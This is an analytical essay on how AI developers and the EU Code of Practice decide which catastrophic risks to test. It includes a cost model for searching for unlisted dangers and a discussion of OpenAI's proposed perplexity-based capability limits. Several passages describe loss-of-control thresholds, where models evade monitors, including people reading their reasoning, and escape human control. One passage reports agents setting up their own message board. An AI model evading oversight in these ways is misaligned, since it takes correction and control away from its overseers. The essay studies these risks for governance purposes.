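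Set-up time changes this result. Suppose a team needs 40 hours to write a threat model before it can start testing each danger. With 24 dangers, the threat models take up 960 of the 1,000 hours, and the company has about a 99% chance of missing each danger. With three, the chance is only about 13%, so the short list is better even if all the dangers are equally severe. Forty hours is probably much too low for a subject like biology. Preparation is therefore a stronger reason for a short list than the testing itself.

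### When is it worth looking for something new?

A company can also keep a short list and set aside some hours to look for dangers that nobody has listed. To see when this is worthwhile, suppose the company has already written its threat models and knows of only one danger. Without any testing, that danger would cause 1,000 expected deaths. Every 100 hours of testing again halves the remaining loss:

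| Hours already spent on the known danger | Expected deaths remaining | Expected deaths prevented by one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 500 | 3.5 |
| 300 | 125 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 31 | 0.2 |
| 700 | 8 | 0.05 |

Suppose also that an hour of open-ended searching has a 1-in-5,000 chance of finding an unlisted danger that would cause 2,000 expected deaths, and that the company could prevent half of those deaths once it knew. An hour of searching would then prevent 2,000 × 0.5 / 5,000 = 0.2 expected deaths.

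After about 511 hours on the known danger, another hour there prevents fewer expected deaths than an hour of searching. If the company has 1,000 hours and switches at that point, it prevents about 70 more expected deaths than if it spent all its time on the known danger.

The answer changes if the company knows of three dangers of this size. Each should get 511 hours of testing, so searching for others is worthwhile only after the first 1,533 hours. A company with 1,000 hours shouldn't search, but one with 2,000 should spend about 467 hours searching. The largest developers therefore have the least justification for testing only the dangers on their lists.

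Nobody knows the real chance of finding something new, but even a hundredfold difference in that chance changes the switching point less than fivefold. The company should switch after 179 hours on each known danger if the chance is 1 in 500, and after 843 hours if it is 1 in 50,000.

In practice, some known tests lose their value faster than in the table. Once every new model passes a virology exam, another hour spent on that exam is worth almost nothing. A manager may still find it hard to justify the search, because in the example with one known danger, 489 hours of searching would have less than a 10% chance of finding anything.

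### Can a company do both?

OpenAI planned to do both in 2023. It admitted that its list of four categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and created a workstream for "unknown unknowns". The workstream was meant to run continually, partly by following outside research and watching for misuse of the company's models.

OpenAI dropped the workstream from its framework in April 2025 and doesn't seem to have published any of the workstream's findings. The research list took over part of its role, but it includes only dangers OpenAI has already identified. The critic who welcomed the change had a point, since nobody can grade a model on a danger that nobody has described. But searching for such dangers doesn't require grading, so OpenAI could have dropped the category and kept staff working on the search.

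Google continues to assess whether severe risks might arise in areas outside its list, as part of its wider research. It gives no timetable or budget for this and no rule for adding an area. Google also uses general benchmarks to help decide whether an updated model has changed enough to need another full assessment. This sensibly saves experts' time, but the full assessment covers only the dangers Google has already chosen.

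The EU Code has the most detailed arrangement:

| Document | Named dangers | Search for others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Continuing workstream |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber; AI self-improvement | Research list of dangers already identified |
| Google, 2026 | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; automated research and misalignment | Continuing assessment within wider research |
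| EU Code, 2025 | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; loss of control | Structured review, at the latest before a model goes on the market |

Developers who sign the Code must always treat its four named dangers as systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. They must also list other possible systemic risks from five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples in the Future of Life Institute's copy include public mental health, discrimination, the environment and concentration of power. OpenAI's criteria leave out many of these harms.

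A candidate then has to pass a second stage. It must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Six other features count in favour of including it, though none is essential:

- The risk grows as models become more capable.
- It grows as more people use them.
- It can arrive faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other risks.
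- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A slow harm can qualify more easily here than under OpenAI's criteria, because speed and irreversibility are only two of several considerations. Gradual disempowerment, for example, depends on very capable AI, could spread through the whole economy and might be impossible to reverse. It is less clear whether a flattering chatbot qualifies. It harms more people as it gains users, but much weaker models can flatter people too, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced models.

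If a risk passes the second stage, the developer has to write scenarios for it, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. METR (2025) includes the same requirement in a model framework for companies following the Code. An open-ended cyber test, for example, might have revealed that agents would set up their own message board, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026. But this testing is meant to improve a developer's understanding of a risk it has already identified, and the Code doesn't require any test of a subject the developer rejected at the second stage.

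CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code could meaningfully improve AI safety if enough companies adopt it. The Code's design is the most promising of the four because developers have to look for other risks before each major release and report to the EU's AI Office. But the Code sets no minimum time for the search, so a developer could satisfy it with a short meeting instead of a thorough investigation.

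### Do legal lists widen attention or fix it?

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 governance framework with the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) in mind, so the framework is some evidence of how the law has affected one company's list. For SB 53, the framework serves as OpenAI's account of how it manages what the act defines as catastrophic risks.

The framework uses the four categories named in the EU Code: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's definitions of cyber and CBRN risk repeat much of the Code's wording. OpenAI's definition of loss of control also covers a model acting alone in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The Code contains no such wording, so this part probably comes from the Californian act.

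The law seems to have added most on loss of control. OpenAI's older framework has no threshold for a model's ability to evade oversight, but the new one has three levels. At the second, a model is roughly as good as an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems reading its reasoning. At the third, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls these levels exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, but even a provisional description gives testers something to design tests around.

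The other additions are less developed. OpenAI has put nuclear and radiological weapons back under a main heading, but it still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. For nuclear and radiological risks, it promises further research and talks with national security experts.

OpenAI's public document has a heading for manipulation but defines no levels for it, which is hard to reconcile with the Code. For each risk the Code names, a developer is supposed to define measurable levels based at least partly on what a model can do, including one that its own model hasn't reached. It may rely entirely on other criteria only for risks the Code doesn't name. The public document is a summary, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

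The Code may have influenced Google too, which added its manipulation threshold in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the final Code with manipulation on its list. The timing doesn't prove a connection, because Google was also doing its own research on manipulation.

The evidence that the Code gets companies to look beyond its named risks is much weaker. OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment" that ended with exactly the four categories in the Code, and its section on identifying risks mentions no candidates that it rejected. Perhaps nothing else qualified, but a company that treated the four as the requirement and the search as a formality would produce the same list.

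The companies that signed the Code meet in a taskforce run by the Commission, and its work so far could help with both listed and unlisted risks. CADE, a project that follows digital policy, reports in *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* that the third meeting discussed how to forecast when models will reach more dangerous levels and how to identify manipulation scenarios. This should help with manipulation, a listed risk that companies have found hard to assess. The fourth meeting, in July 2026, considered how information on the real-world use of models could support risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information could also reveal unlisted dangers, because a danger can show up in how people use a model even if nobody anticipated it.

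A legal list can also become outdated. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. If the length of hacking task that models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold in two years. The same experts worried in 2025 that AI Office staff had so many urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to watch the frontier of AI development. They wanted a unit of technical experts to do this. Without one, the regulator would have the same gap OpenAI left when it dropped its workstream.

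So far, the law has made OpenAI write about more dangers than it had chosen to track, but it has added only ones that legislators and the Code's drafters had already thought of.

### Could a general limit replace the list?

If companies limited a model's overall capability, they wouldn't need to foresee every danger. OpenAI proposed limits of this kind on 30 November 2026 (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

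OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for safeguards at each threshold and limits on how far AI surpasses people. Those limits could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The requirements for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor a model, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have become more capable.

The proposed measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki makes the case for it in an essay from 22 November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He gives the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's internal code, where a lower number means better predictions. Assuming he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the figures convert as follows:

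| Log-perplexity | Roughly as uncertain as choosing between | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 equally likely options | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki doesn't know what the abilities in the last row will be, and says "we may not be testing for them today". A general limit is attractive mainly because it could make a company stop and check its safeguards before anyone has identified the new danger. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as finding a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

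Perplexity may not be an adequate measure for this, though. It reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses the large gains from reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During part of that period, METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress.

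Pachocki also admits that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of any text is impossible to predict. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a fall of 0.05 could matter much more at 0.70 than at 0.90. Companies would have to set each new limit without knowing how much more.

Comparison between companies has been possible in at least one case. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, thezvi notes. But Microsoft had access to OpenAI's evaluation data and tokenizes text in the same way. Other companies would need a shared set of test data and a measure that doesn't depend on how they tokenize text.

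OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, according to Infocom. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reported that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

For now, a general measure may be more useful for deciding how hard to look for new dangers. If a company's next model predicts text far better than its last one, the company has more reason to expect abilities that nobody has listed, and should set aside more time for open-ended testing. It can do this with its own scores, even if the industry never agrees on a common limit.
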